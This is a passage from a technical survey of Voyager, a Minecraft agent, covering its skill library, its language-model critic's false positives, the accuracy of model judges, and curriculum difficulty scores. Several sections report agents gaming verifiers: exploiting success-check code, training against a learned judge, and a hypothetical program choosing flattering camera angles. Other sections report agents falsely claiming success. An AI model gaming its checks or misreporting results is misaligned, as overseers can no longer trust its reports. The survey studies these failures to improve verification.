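A false positive makes this worse, because the stored program never worked. The following example is invented but uses the functions as Wang and colleagues print them.

An agent with 3 coal gets the task "Mine 5 coal". Its program calls `mineBlock` for five pieces of coal ore. The function mines up to the requested number of nearby blocks and raises no error if it finds fewer. Here it mines only two, but the program prints "5 coal mined" without checking, as GPT-4's programs often do. The inventory now contains 5 coal, so the critic marks the task as successful.

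Later, with no coal left, the agent has to smelt five pieces of raw iron. GPT-4 retrieves the coal program and calls it, but the agent again finds only two pieces of coal. Voyager's smelting function uses one piece of fuel per item, so the agent runs out of fuel after smelting two pieces of iron. The chat log contains a false statement that the agent mined five pieces of coal, followed by an error about fuel.

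GPT-4 might still solve the problem, since its prompt includes the inventory and the code of the retrieved skill. It could add a check to the new program, but the faulty skill would stay in the library for the next task. If GPT-4 doesn't find the fault in four rounds, Voyager records smelting as too hard and mining coal as completed. The proposer then has inaccurate information about what the agent can do, and it is unlikely to set the coal task again because its instructions discourage repetition.

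*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a similar fault from real training runs of PSN, a Minecraft agent that can repair its stored skills. A program for collecting iron and fuel called another program, `ensureFuel`, and was written as if there would always be enough fuel once `ensureFuel` finished. `ensureFuel` didn't check this, so the first program carried on without enough fuel and the later steps failed. PSN eventually changed both programs.

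Such errors spread further in Voyager the more often its skills call one another. Shi and colleagues ran Voyager six times with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a small open model, and found that almost none of its skills were called by another skill. This limits how far errors spread through calls, although GPT-4 can still copy a fault from any of the five programs in its prompt.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of Voyager's library for programs stored after a false positive. The closest evidence comes from *OpenSkill* (2026), which describes an agent that develops skills for computer tasks and tests them with its own verifier. The verifier and the ground-truth tests disagreed on 33 tasks, with 25 false positives and 8 false negatives. Some false positives were outputs that were largely correct but failed on edge cases. These counts show that wrongly approved skills are a real problem, but they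 are weak evidence of how common such skills are in Minecraft. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that almost no system retests a stored procedure when reusing it.

### What Voyager achieved

Voyager obtained an average of 63 different items across three runs of 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of code generation, which is 3.3 times as many as the best baseline. The published lists show 63, 58 and 67 items, so no run fell far below the average.

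The baselines were ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action; Reflexion, which adds reflection on past failures; and AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals. Wang and colleagues adapted all three to Minecraft from text tasks. The table shows the average number of iterations each method needed to make its first tool of each kind, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Method | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
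|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| Voyager without library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | none |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | none |
| ReAct and Reflexion | none | none | none | none |

AutoGPT's row doesn't fit the stated limit of 160 iterations. The item list for one of its runs contains no tools, and the paper reports a spread of 103 around the average of 135, which can't be a standard deviation if all three runs finished within the limit. Presumably at least one run went on longer. The extra iterations would have helped AutoGPT, so the discrepancy doesn't weaken the case for Voyager.

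More importantly, the results show only that Voyager's whole design works much better than the adapted baselines. The baselines had one standing instruction, to explore and get as many items as possible, while Voyager had a curriculum, a critic and a skill library. ReAct didn't receive the interpreter's error messages. All the methods acted through the same high-level interface, so none had to play from the screen.

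The transfer experiment isolates the library's effect better. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it hadn't done before, with three attempts at each and a limit of 50 iterations. GPT-4 divided the tasks into subgoals. The table gives the successes out of three, with the average number of iterations in brackets.

| Method | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
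|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) |
| Voyager without library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) |
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library and in all 12 with it, so the library mainly made it faster in these attempts. The speed-up is also indirect evidence that many of the stored programs worked, since a library full of broken ones would probably have slowed the agent down, but we can't tell from it how many bad entries GPT-4 had to work around.

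### Repairing and pruning the library

Shi and colleagues' PSN is the best-designed of the recent studies on maintaining skills, because it tests repair in Minecraft and runs Voyager with the same language models. When a task fails, a language model examines a record of which skills ran and the state each left. It traces the failure from the top-level program down through the skills it called, then edits them from the bottom up.

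PSN edits reliable skills less often, so that one failure doesn't ruin a program that usually works. Each skill has a value $V$, its success rate minus a penalty for uncertainty that shrinks with use. The probability of an edit is

$$P(\text{edit}) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(5\,(0.6 - V)\big) + 0.1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A skill with $V = 0$ has a 96 percent chance of an edit after it receives blame, and one with $V = 1$ has a 21 percent chance. This protection has a weakness if the verifier is wrong. A faulty skill that keeps passing will build up a high value, and PSN will then be slower to repair it.

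With GPT-5-mini as the language model, PSN made diamond tools in all six runs, after 35 iterations on average. Voyager made them in two of six runs, averaging 99 iterations in those two. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, PSN again succeeded in all six runs and Voyager in one. A version of PSN without the repair step reached iron tools about as quickly as the full system but failed to make diamond tools in any of three runs. There were few runs, but the results were consistent across two models, so repair probably matters for long tasks.

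Shi and colleagues also retested earlier tasks as the agents learned new ones, and Voyager's success rate on them fell sharply. Wang and colleagues had argued that a skill library protects against this kind of forgetting. A stored program doesn't change by itself, but Voyager writes new code for each task, and a larger library gives it more chances to retrieve an unhelpful program.

When Claude Opus 4.5 reorganized Voyager's 58 skills once to remove repeated code, the resulting agent succeeded on 69 percent of a fixed series of tasks, compared with 85 percent for PSN. PSN also merges and reorganizes skills, but it does so as it plays, and it reverses a change if success on recent tasks drops by more than 20 percent.

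Outside Minecraft, *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 166 office tasks in related groups. The models started each group without skills and updated their libraries after every task. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 63 to 71 percent, while GPT-5.3 Codex's fell from 52 to 46 percent. Most models could write skills, but they differed in whether they could recognize and repair bad ones. An incorrect skill often carried the same mistake into later tasks, even though the models received feedback from each task's own tests, which is more than Voyager gets.

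Other systems try to remove bad skills or keep them out. *SkillBrew* (2026) reruns the same episode with and without a skill, then asks a model whether to keep, rewrite or remove it. *Selm* (2026) accepts a change to the library only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) merges, repairs and retires skills, and can raise the risk score of a skill that depends on a risky one. It succeeded on 79.5 percent of text-only household tasks, 8.8 points above the best alternative. Cleaning the library for other agents that rely on retrieval added only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

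These methods depend on reliable evidence about which runs succeeded. Song and colleagues compare each plan with an annotated solution, and Zhao and colleagues have a test for every task. Voyager would have to rely on the same critic that approved the skill. *SkillRevise* (2026), which repairs skills using a verifier's results, notes that repeating an evaluation can't reveal a requirement that the verifier doesn't check. It also cautions that its findings don't establish what happens when an agent defines its own success criteria, as Voyager does.

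## How the agent decides that it has succeeded

Voyager's critic, the second instance of GPT-4, controls which programs enter the skill library and which tasks the proposer treats as finished. It is prompted to give its reasoning first, then a verdict and, after a failure, a critique with advice.

### What the critic sees

The critic receives the task, GPT-3.5's advice on how to do it, and most of the state description that the proposer gets. Wang and colleagues leave out nearby creatures and recently seen blocks because these don't help it judge whether a task is complete. The prompt explains how to interpret the rest of the description. For mining and smelting tasks, the critic only needs to check the final inventory. Exceeding the requirement counts as success, so two oak logs and two spruce logs satisfy "Mine 3 wood logs".

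The inventory is good evidence when the task is to obtain an item. For other tasks, the critic has to infer an event from its after-effects. The prompt has worked examples of two such inferences: the agent has killed a zombie if its inventory contains rotten flesh, and it has eaten if its hunger bar is full.

Under Minecraft's ordinary rules, both inferences can produce false positives and false negatives. An agent that killed a zombie an hour ago may still carry the flesh, so it passes a new zombie task without fighting. Some zombies drop no flesh, so an agent can kill one and still fail the task. An agent that was never hungry passes an eating task without eating. A very hungry agent can eat bread and fail because its hunger bar still isn't full.

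Wang and colleagues describe only one error by the critic, which did not always recognize string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Its prompt connects rotten flesh with zombies but has no example for spiders. They mention no false positives, but these are harder to notice because the agent stores the program and moves on, whereas a false negative leaves it visibly stuck. They published accuracy figures for skill retrieval but none for the critic.

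### What the ablation measured

To measure the critic's contribution, Wang and colleagues removed it. For each task, the agent wrote a program and revised it three times without a verdict or critique. The number of different items the agent obtained fell by 73 percent, from 63 to about 17, the largest drop from removing any type of feedback they tested.

This result shows that the critic is useful, but not that it is accurate. Without a verdict, the agent can't stop early, so it spends four rounds on every task and attempts only 40 tasks in 160 iterations. With the critic, an agent that succeeds in the first round can spend the other three on something else. The agent without a critic also keeps revising programs that already work, and it doesn't get the critic's advice. A critic that was wrong fairly often would still provide most of these benefits. To measure accuracy, the researchers would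 have needed to compare the critic's verdicts with the game's state, or replace the critic with an inventory check and see whether the item count rose.

A critic isn't enough by itself. The Reflexion baseline used the same critic and found only five items in each run. AutoGPT had no critic and treated a subgoal as complete whenever the code ran without an error, yet it found 11, 22 and 25 items in its three runs.

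It is also unclear how much the content of the critique matters. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, describes an experiment on 252 failed programs. Asking the model for a new program, up to five times, fixed 68.3 percent of the failures. Adding stock advice for the type of failure raised this to 85.3 percent, but advice meant for a different type of failure raised it to 86.1 percent. This suggests that a critique can help a model even when it misidentifies what went wrong, though Voyager's critiques are more specific than the stock advice and may help more.

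### Why the same critic does worse on hard tasks

Suppose the critic approves 10 percent of the programs that fail and rejects 5 percent of those that work. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Voyager. If 300 of 1,000 programs work, the critic approves 285 of them, along with 70 of the 700 that fail. About 20 percent of the approved programs therefore don't work.

On a harder task, perhaps only 5 percent of programs work. The critic then approves about 48 of the 50 good programs and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so about 67 percent of the approved programs are wrong. The critic is no less accurate than before, but there are many more failures for it to pass by mistake. In general, if $s$ is the true success rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $n$ the false-negative rate, the share of approved programs that are wrong is

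$$\frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f+s(1-n)}.$$

Retries don't change this share if the rates stay the same in every round, but they give the critic more chances to approve a bad program. The table shows what happens over Voyager's four rounds.

| True success rate per round | Approved programs that are wrong | Tasks approved within four rounds | Tasks wrongly approved within four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 98% | 6% |
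| 30% | 20% | 83% | 16% |
| 5% | 67% | 46% | 31% |
| 0% | 100% | 34% | 34% |

The last row represents an impossible task. If the critic's error rate were the same for impossible tasks, Voyager would record about a third of them as completed.

False positives matter far more than false negatives here. At a true success rate of 5 percent, eliminating false negatives would only reduce the share of accepted programs that are wrong from 67 to 66 percent. Reducing that share to 10 percent would require cutting the false-positive rate from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. Voyager is partly protected because its proposer avoids tasks that seem too hard, but the proposer's estimates of difficulty also depend on the critic's verdicts.

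The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but Voyager's critic runs at temperature zero, so it will tend to give the same verdict on the same evidence. An agent carrying old rotten flesh would probably pass every zombie task, rather than one in ten. The critic can therefore have a low average error rate and still be wrong almost every time about a few kinds of task.

### Retries as a search for approval

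Retrying until the critic approves is a search for a program that the critic accepts, which may not be a program that works. Four attempts is a weak search, but the critique guides it by describing what the critic would accept.

One of the examples in the critic's prompt shows how this could go wrong. The task is to deposit useless items in a chest, and after the attempt the agent's inventory still fills 28 slots. The critic rejects the attempt because 28 is more than 20, a limit the task doesn't mention, and advises depositing more items until only 20 slots are full. It suggests suitable items, such as diorite and feathers, but a program could also reach the limit by depositing useful ones, such as the agent's iron pickaxe.

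*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) tests a stronger version of this problem with a coding agent that improves its robot-control skills through practice. In one condition the agent could read the code that decides success, and in the other it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. On 16 tasks where that code disagreed with the written instructions, the agent that had read the code succeeded in 51.6 percent of test episodes and the other agent in 27.8 percent. When Li and colleagues rewrote the criteria to match the instructions, the success rates for the same episodes were 45.0 and 47.2 percent, respectively. The whole advantage came from satisfying details of the test that were not in the instructions. Voyager's code-writing model gets much less information than the agent that read the code, since its prompt mentions only that the check uses the final inventory.

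An agent is much more likely to exploit a judge's mistakes when it is trained on the judge's scores. CriticHack, another study that Li and colleagues describe, trained a robot policy using a learned model's scores as the reward. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot handled the wrong object rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The learned model was reasonably good at telling success from failure overall but worse than chance at recognizing wrong-object failures, and training amplified the effect of that weakness. Systems such as SIMA 2, which train the agent on a model's scores, face this risk more than Voyager does.

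A judge can become less reliable even if nobody optimizes against it. Li and colleagues also report on a robot controller that researchers improved using only successes confirmed by the simulator, raising its success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 percent. Before the improvement, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, accepted as successes 31.1 percent of the failures in which the object was left hanging in the air. Afterward, it accepted 50.0 percent of the failures of this kind that remained. The easily recognized failures had mostly disappeared, so a larger proportion of the rest were ones the judge couldn't detect.

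The worst case in the survey comes from *SEAR* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents practise on 330 simulated robot tasks. One agent had to build its own success detector and calibrated it on only 16 episodes. The detector later reported 699 successes, 91 percent of them false. Each report ended the attempt and was stored in the agent's memory as a fact. That run scored 4.6 percent, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent. Three runs are too few to isolate the cause, but Voyager would store a false positive in much the same way.

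### Adding screenshots

Voyager's proposer isn't allowed to set building tasks because its critic can't see what the agent built. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and gave the proposer, code writer and critic a screenshot from the agent's point of view. It also rewrote the prompts to encourage building and made the screenshot the critic's main evidence for spatial tasks.

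Smyth and Suglia tested the agent ten times on each of five structures: a three-block pole, a four-by-four wall, a small staircase, a Nether portal and a three-tier pyramid. Half of the attempts were in flat worlds and half in ordinary terrain. They then checked the results by hand.

| Structure | Successes according to the critic | Successes after manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 | 7 |
| Wall | 2 | 2 |
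| Stairs | 6 | 6 |
| Portal | 1 | 1 |
| Pyramid | 4 | 2 |
| Total, out of 50 | 20 | 18 |

Only one published table appears to count a Voyager-style critic's false positives in Minecraft. The critic passed two of the 32 failed attempts, about 6 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 percent. Both errors involved pyramids, and half of the critic's pyramid approvals were wrong. A single screenshot can't show the far side of a pyramid, and the critic has to judge whether three centred layers are each the right size. The table has no false negatives, but covers only the final result of each attempt, so it can't show whether the critic rejected a good structure in an earlier round.

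When the agent chose its own building tasks, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures per run of 50 iterations. Smyth and Suglia describe a manual check only for the five set structures, so some of the structures the agent chose itself may also be false positives.

Screenshots create a new problem because the agent chooses where to take them from. The code-writing prompt tells it to move to a good viewpoint after building, but Smyth and Suglia found that it sometimes chose a poor one. In their tests these were only mistakes, but the code being judged still controls the evidence the critic uses. A program that showed a bad structure from a flattering angle would pass, and retrying until the critic approves would favour such programs.

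### How accurate model judges are

Other research gives a better idea of how often such judges are wrong, although most of it is about robots or computer tasks. The broadest test for robots is *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which asked 13 models whether each of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures. Random guessing scores 0.50.

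The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. It did well when an object had visibly moved to the right or wrong place. On assembly tasks, where a peg might stop just short of its hole, no model scored above 0.60. Models trained to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest of the general-purpose models. In one data source that contained only failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 40 percent of them. Newer models may do better, but the low scores on assembly tasks suggest that the recordings often don't show the decisive detail clearly.

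Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that the model tended to interpret ambiguous evidence as success. Li and colleagues report the same tendency elsewhere. A judge used in the RoboTwin 2.0 project marked 61 of 101 failed runs as successful. An evaluator called Thea agreed with the ground truth on 93.3 percent of 90 checks, but all its errors were false positives, which harm a skill library more than false negatives do.

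Judges of computer-using agents do better on average. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three models matched human labels on 88 to 92 percent of 126 attempts and rarely disagreed with people about whether the agent had completed the task. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared judges with the majority opinion of three people on 100 attempts by agents that use software tools. Its strictest judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, passed 2 of 56 failures but rejected 12 of 44 successes. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier of simulated customer-service work for a shop missed 39 percent of the invalid outcomes. *VeriCUA* (2026) found that a vision-language judge passed 28 percent of failures on desktop tasks, while a verifier that collected its own evidence passed 14 percent.

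The next table uses the earlier formula to show what share of approved attempts would be wrong if each judge kept these error rates on tasks with a true success rate of 30 or 5 percent.

| Judge | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Wrong approvals at 30% true success | Wrong approvals at 5% true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot runs in RoboTwin 2.0 (Li and colleagues) | 60% | 45% | 72% | 95% |
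| Shop service (*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*) | 39% | 17% | 53% | 90% |
| Desktop tasks, ordinary judge (*VeriCUA*) | 28% | 25% | 46% | 88% |
| Desktop tasks, judge that collects evidence (*VeriCUA*) | 14% | 29% | 31% | 79% |
| Tool use, Claude Sonnet (*MM-ToolSandBox*) | 4% | 27% | 10% | 48% |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the rates come from different tasks and different mixtures of success and failure. The figures also don't transfer directly to Minecraft, where checking whether the agent has an iron pickaxe is easier than most of these judgments. But on tasks where the agent succeeds only one time in twenty, almost half of even the strictest judge's approvals would be wrong.

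### A different judge, or more evidence

Voyager uses the same model to propose a task, attempt it and judge the result. One concern is self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own outputs, which Navasardyan and colleagues list among the known biases of judges that read text. Li and colleagues mention an early example from chemistry, in which GPT-4 as a grader could not distinguish its own clearly wrong answers from those of ChemCrow, an agent with specialist chemistry tools.

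Self-preference of this kind has little chance to affect Voyager's critic, because the critic sees the inventory and not the program. A shared misunderstanding of the game is a more likely problem. For example, GPT-4 often tried to burn cobblestone as fuel, which the game doesn't allow. If the proposer and the critic have the same wrong idea of what a task involves, the critic will approve the wrong result. Wang and colleagues ran a version in which GPT-3.5 wrote the code and GPT-4 remained the critic, but they published only the item counts, so we can't tell whether the critic was stricter with another model's work.

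A judge from another company may not have the same blind spots. *VRIQ* (2026), a study of how well models describe visual puzzles, checked for bias by having Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the judgments of GPT-5.2. The two agreed on 97.4 percent of labels, so the choice of judge hardly mattered there, but agreement doesn't rule out mistakes that both models make. The detectors in FailBench made fairly different errors, yet a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone. The vote scored only 0.55 on contact-rich assembly, where adding judges can't help if the recording doesn't show whether the peg went in.

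More information helps only if the judge can use it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether models could spot customer-service agents that falsely claimed success. No judge scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random true success above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. Giving Claude Sonnet the full specification of the correct outcome changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632. The judges tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished the job, even if those actions had changed nothing. In *BrowserArena* (2025), which had judges choose the better of two web agents, GPT-4o agreed with people 79 percent of the time when it read a text record of the agents' actions. Adding animated screen recordings reduced this to 68 percent, although the test covered only 25 tasks.

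Some information is misleading. Li and colleagues report an experiment that added a log line to video of a robot that was getting further from completing its task. When the line claimed that the robot was making progress, judges that had been right switched to a wrong verdict 10 to 35 percentage points more often than when the line was neutral. Voyager's programs print similar claims, such as "5 raw iron smelted", but its critic never receives the chat log. Withholding the program's own account of what it did was a good design choice, whether or not Wang and colleagues made it for this reason.

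Success checks are more accurate when the evidence targets the point in doubt. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model find the part of the image that would decide the outcome, then cropped the recording to that area. This raised the best detector's score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. Li and colleagues describe a study of simulated flying robots in which the agent could write a small program to move the camera or test a suspected problem whenever the result was unclear. False claims of completion fell from 25 in 60 trials to 5. A Minecraft critic could similarly check the pyramid by walking around it or requesting the block at each position.

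### Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion

For many Minecraft tasks, a program can check whether the agent has succeeded by reading the game's state. In *StructAgent* (2026), each subgoal consists of a verb, an item and a number, such as crafting one iron pickaxe, and the agent moves on only when an inventory check confirms it. The agent succeeded on 76 percent of its Minecraft tasks, compared with a published 59 percent for an earlier agent, though the two agents also differ in other ways. *GameWorld* (2026) extends the approach to 34 games by adding code that exposes 233 pieces of game state to the evaluator. People chose each of these by hand, and this manual work is the main drawback of state checks.

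A state check also has to test the right condition. An agent that already owns an iron pickaxe would pass a simple inventory test for crafting one. Comparing the inventory before and after the attempt would fix this and the problem of leftover rotten flesh. Minecraft records how many of each creature a player has killed, so a checker could count spider kills instead of looking for string.

Even carefully built checks contain mistakes. Li and colleagues describe an audit of seven robot simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One benchmark counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4 to 53.2 percent, moving the method from last place to first. These errors are at least visible in the code, and correcting an error once fixes it for every later verdict.

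Checks written by a language model take less labour than hand-written ones but are less reliable. On *VeriCUA*'s desktop tasks, the generated checks passed 26 percent of failed attempts, only slightly fewer than the 28 percent passed by the vision-language judge. Some of the checks tested the wrong place for the result because the model had written them without first inspecting the application.

Testing a program again in a fresh world can catch failures that the critic mistakenly approved the first time. Suppose again that 5 percent of programs work and the critic passes 10 percent of failures. If the critic's errors were independent and good programs worked every time, requiring two approvals instead of one would reduce the share of approved programs that are wrong from 67 to 17 percent. Requiring three would reduce it to 2 percent. Repeating the test in the same world would help much less,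 because the same leftover items would be there and the critic would probably make the same mistake. A new world with an empty inventory removes those items, and would also have exposed the fault in Voyager's plank-making program, which fails when the agent starts without a log.

*SEAR* gives a reason to do this outside Minecraft too, since its real robot did better during practice than on new scenes. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) requires repeated tests before it accepts a change to a robot's code. The change must increase successes on a separate set of layouts by more than the usual variation between runs, without harming performance on other tasks. In Minecraft, most of the extra work would be preparation, because a smelting program needs iron ore before it can be tested, though the tester could supply the ore with a game command.

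People remain the best judges of tasks such as building a cosy house, but they are slow and don't always agree. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three users reviewed 30 generated robot tasks and approved 80, 63 and 41 percent of them. Human time is probably better spent auditing the automatic verifier than replacing it. If a person tested 60 randomly chosen programs from a large library and found no faults, the share of faulty programs in the whole library would probably be below 5 percent. The Voyager library that Shi and colleagues reorganized had only 58 skills, so one person could test them all.

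## How task difficulty is estimated, and what happens when it becomes a target

The verifier's verdicts determine which programs to keep and also show how often the agent succeeds at each task. A curriculum needs an estimate of this success rate to avoid tasks that are trivial or hopeless. Voyager uses a language model to judge difficulty. Most systems that train an agent measure it instead, and some also reward the task proposer for proposing tasks of the right difficulty.

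### Asking the model

Voyager prompts GPT-4 to propose a next task that "should not be too hard", but doesn't give it success rates. Voyager would have little data to calculate them from, because it normally moves on from a task after one success. Its list of completed tasks doesn't show whether a task succeeded in the first round or barely succeeded in the fourth.

This method is crude, but nothing rewards GPT-4 for proposing tasks of a particular difficulty. A trained proposer, by contrast, is rewarded according to how the agent does on the tasks it proposes, so it learns to propose more of the kinds that earned the most reward. The measured difficulty then becomes a proxy objective, and Goodhart's law applies to the proposer as well as to the agent.

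### Four ways to score a task

The simplest method is to measure the agent's success rate on each task and keep the tasks whose rates fall within a set band. For example, the agent might try each task ten times, and the curriculum would keep the tasks on which it succeeded three to seven times. Ten attempts give a noisy estimate. A task with a true success rate of 10 percent falls within this band about 7 percent of the time, and a task with a true rate of 50 percent falls outside it about 11 percent of the time.

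Learnability replaces the band's cutoffs with a smooth curve. It is defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* traces the score to Tzannetos and colleagues (2023). It peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls to zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The formula makes sense because an agent that learns by trial and error needs both successes and failures to compare, and the chance that two attempts end differently is $2p(1-p)$, twice the learnability.

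Learning progress is the change in an agent's success rate with practice. An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 20 to 40 percent has made progress of 0.2. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* estimates learning progress by fitting a straight line to up to seven recent measurements of the success rate and taking the slope.

Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a task and the agent's score. If a perfect player would always succeed and the agent succeeds 40 percent of the time, its regret is 0.6.

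The scores can disagree sharply, as these invented Minecraft figures show:

| Task | Success rate, before and now | Best possible | In a 30–70% band? | Learnability | Learning progress | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft planks | 95%, 95% | 100% | No | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Smelt iron | 20%, 40% | 100% | Yes | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Get flint from seven blocks of gravel | 52%, 52% | 52% | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
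| Mine a diamond | 0%, 0% | 100% | No | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Craft a copper sword | 0%, 0% | 0% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flint task depends on luck. A block of gravel normally drops flint one time in ten, so an agent that may break only seven blocks gets flint about half the time, however skilled it is. Learnability ranks this task above smelting iron and always will, because practice never moves the success rate away from about half.

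Intermediate difficulty is also a poor guide to a task's usefulness when success doesn't depend on luck, because an agent can succeed half the time at a task that teaches it nothing useful. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* reports Craftax experiments in which a curriculum of intermediate-difficulty tasks did worse across 256 goals than one based on learning progress.

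Learning progress is correctly scored as zero for the flint task when the curriculum measures success rates precisely. But with only 20 attempts per measurement, two estimates of the task's success rate will typically differ by about 0.13 through chance alone. Many curricula use the absolute value of the change so that the agent returns to skills it is forgetting, so they count chance differences in either direction as progress. Learning progress also can't distinguish mining a diamond from crafting a copper sword, because the agent has never succeeded at either.

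Regret does separate those two, but it gives the diamond the highest score, even if the agent is far from ready to learn it. A bigger problem is that nobody knows the best possible score in a complicated world. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes. Positive value loss averages how much better an episode went than the agent had predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo uses the agent's best result so far in place of the best possible one. On the flint task, a single lucky success would set that best result at 100 percent, and the estimated regret would be 0.48 even though the true regret is zero.

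*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked such estimates and found that they tracked the agent's success rate, not its regret. Agents therefore spent a large part of training on levels they had already mastered. The paper recommends choosing levels by learnability instead. This is sensible where skill determines the outcome, but it brings back the flint problem in games with a lot of luck.

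### How verifier errors change the scores

All four scores assume that the curriculum knows when the agent has succeeded. Suppose that a verifier rejects a share $m$ of successes and passes a share $f$ of failures. If the agent's true success rate is $p$, its measured rate is

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

If the verifier mistakenly passes an impossible task, such as the copper sword, 30 percent of the time, the measured success rate is 0.3 and the learnability is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, even though the true success rate is zero. A real task with an exact check and a success rate of 20 percent scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the curriculum will rank the impossible task higher.

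The ranking is wrong here because the verifier is less accurate on one task than on the other. If a verifier with $f = 0.3$ and $m = 0.05$ judged both, the real task would have a measured success rate of 43 percent and a learnability of about 0.245, and would rank first. But error rates probably differ between tasks when a language model can propose anything, since it is much easier to check whether an agent has made an iron pickaxe than whether it has built a pyramid. Among impossible tasks, learnability is highest for those on which the verifier's false-positive rate is closest to 50 percent.

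Learning progress is less affected by constant verifier errors. If an impossible task passes 30 percent of the time before and after practice, its measured progress is zero. But an agent in training may learn to fool the verifier. If the false-positive rate on the impossible task rises from 30 to 60 percent, the curriculum records progress of 0.3, the same as for a real skill whose pass rate rose by that amount. It then assigns more practice on the task, which gives the agent more opportunity to learn the trick. Verifier errors also multiply the measured progress on real tasks by $1-m-f$. With the same error rates as before, a real gain of 20 points would appear as 13.

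These results follow from the definitions, not from experiments. No published experiment appears to test them directly by setting the verifier's error rate separately for each task and counting how much practice each task receives. The CriticHack robot study provides some evidence for one of the assumptions, that agents learn to fool a judge. Training on a model's scores increased the kind of failure that the model was worst at recognizing. But the tasks in that study did not come from a curriculum that responded to the scores.

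### Asymmetric self-play and PAIRED

Researchers trained proposers before they used language models for the job. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trace the idea to papers from 2017 and 2018 on navigation and control. In the 2017 paper, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained two agents called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops, and Bob has to reach the same state or undo what she did. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, Alice's reward is

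$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. If she takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, she earns $7\gamma$. If Bob is as fast as she is, she earns nothing. Alice therefore does best with tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob, which discourages her from simply wandering a long way. This arrangement is called asymmetric self-play because the two agents have different jobs.

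In asymmetric self-play, Alice has to carry out each task before Bob tries it, so she can't propose an impossible one, such as crafting a copper sword in a game that doesn't have one. A program can also check whether Bob succeeded by comparing two states of the simulator. When a language model writes the task as a sentence, nothing guarantees that the task is possible or that a program can check whether it was completed.

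PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a form of unsupervised environment design, in which a teacher creates levels and a student learns to solve them. It trains the teacher to maximize an estimate of regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the student's score. To estimate the best possible score, PAIRED uses the score of a second student, the antagonist. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's score minus that of the first student, the protagonist. If the antagonist solves a maze 80 percent of the time and the protagonist 30 percent, the teacher earns 0.5. A maze with no exit earns the teacher nothing, because neither student can solve it.

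The antagonist is only another learner, so the teacher also earns nothing from a useful maze that defeats both students. PAIRED's protection against impossible tasks depends on an accurate verifier. If the antagonist fools the verifier on an impossible task 60 percent of the time and the protagonist does so only 10 percent of the time, the teacher again earns the difference, 0.5.

### Language models that set problems for themselves

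Since 2025, researchers have trained language models to propose problems for language models to solve. Most of these systems work with text, code or formal proofs. The main results below are the best available evidence of what happens when a proposer optimizes a difficulty score, but none of them comes from an embodied agent in a game or simulator.

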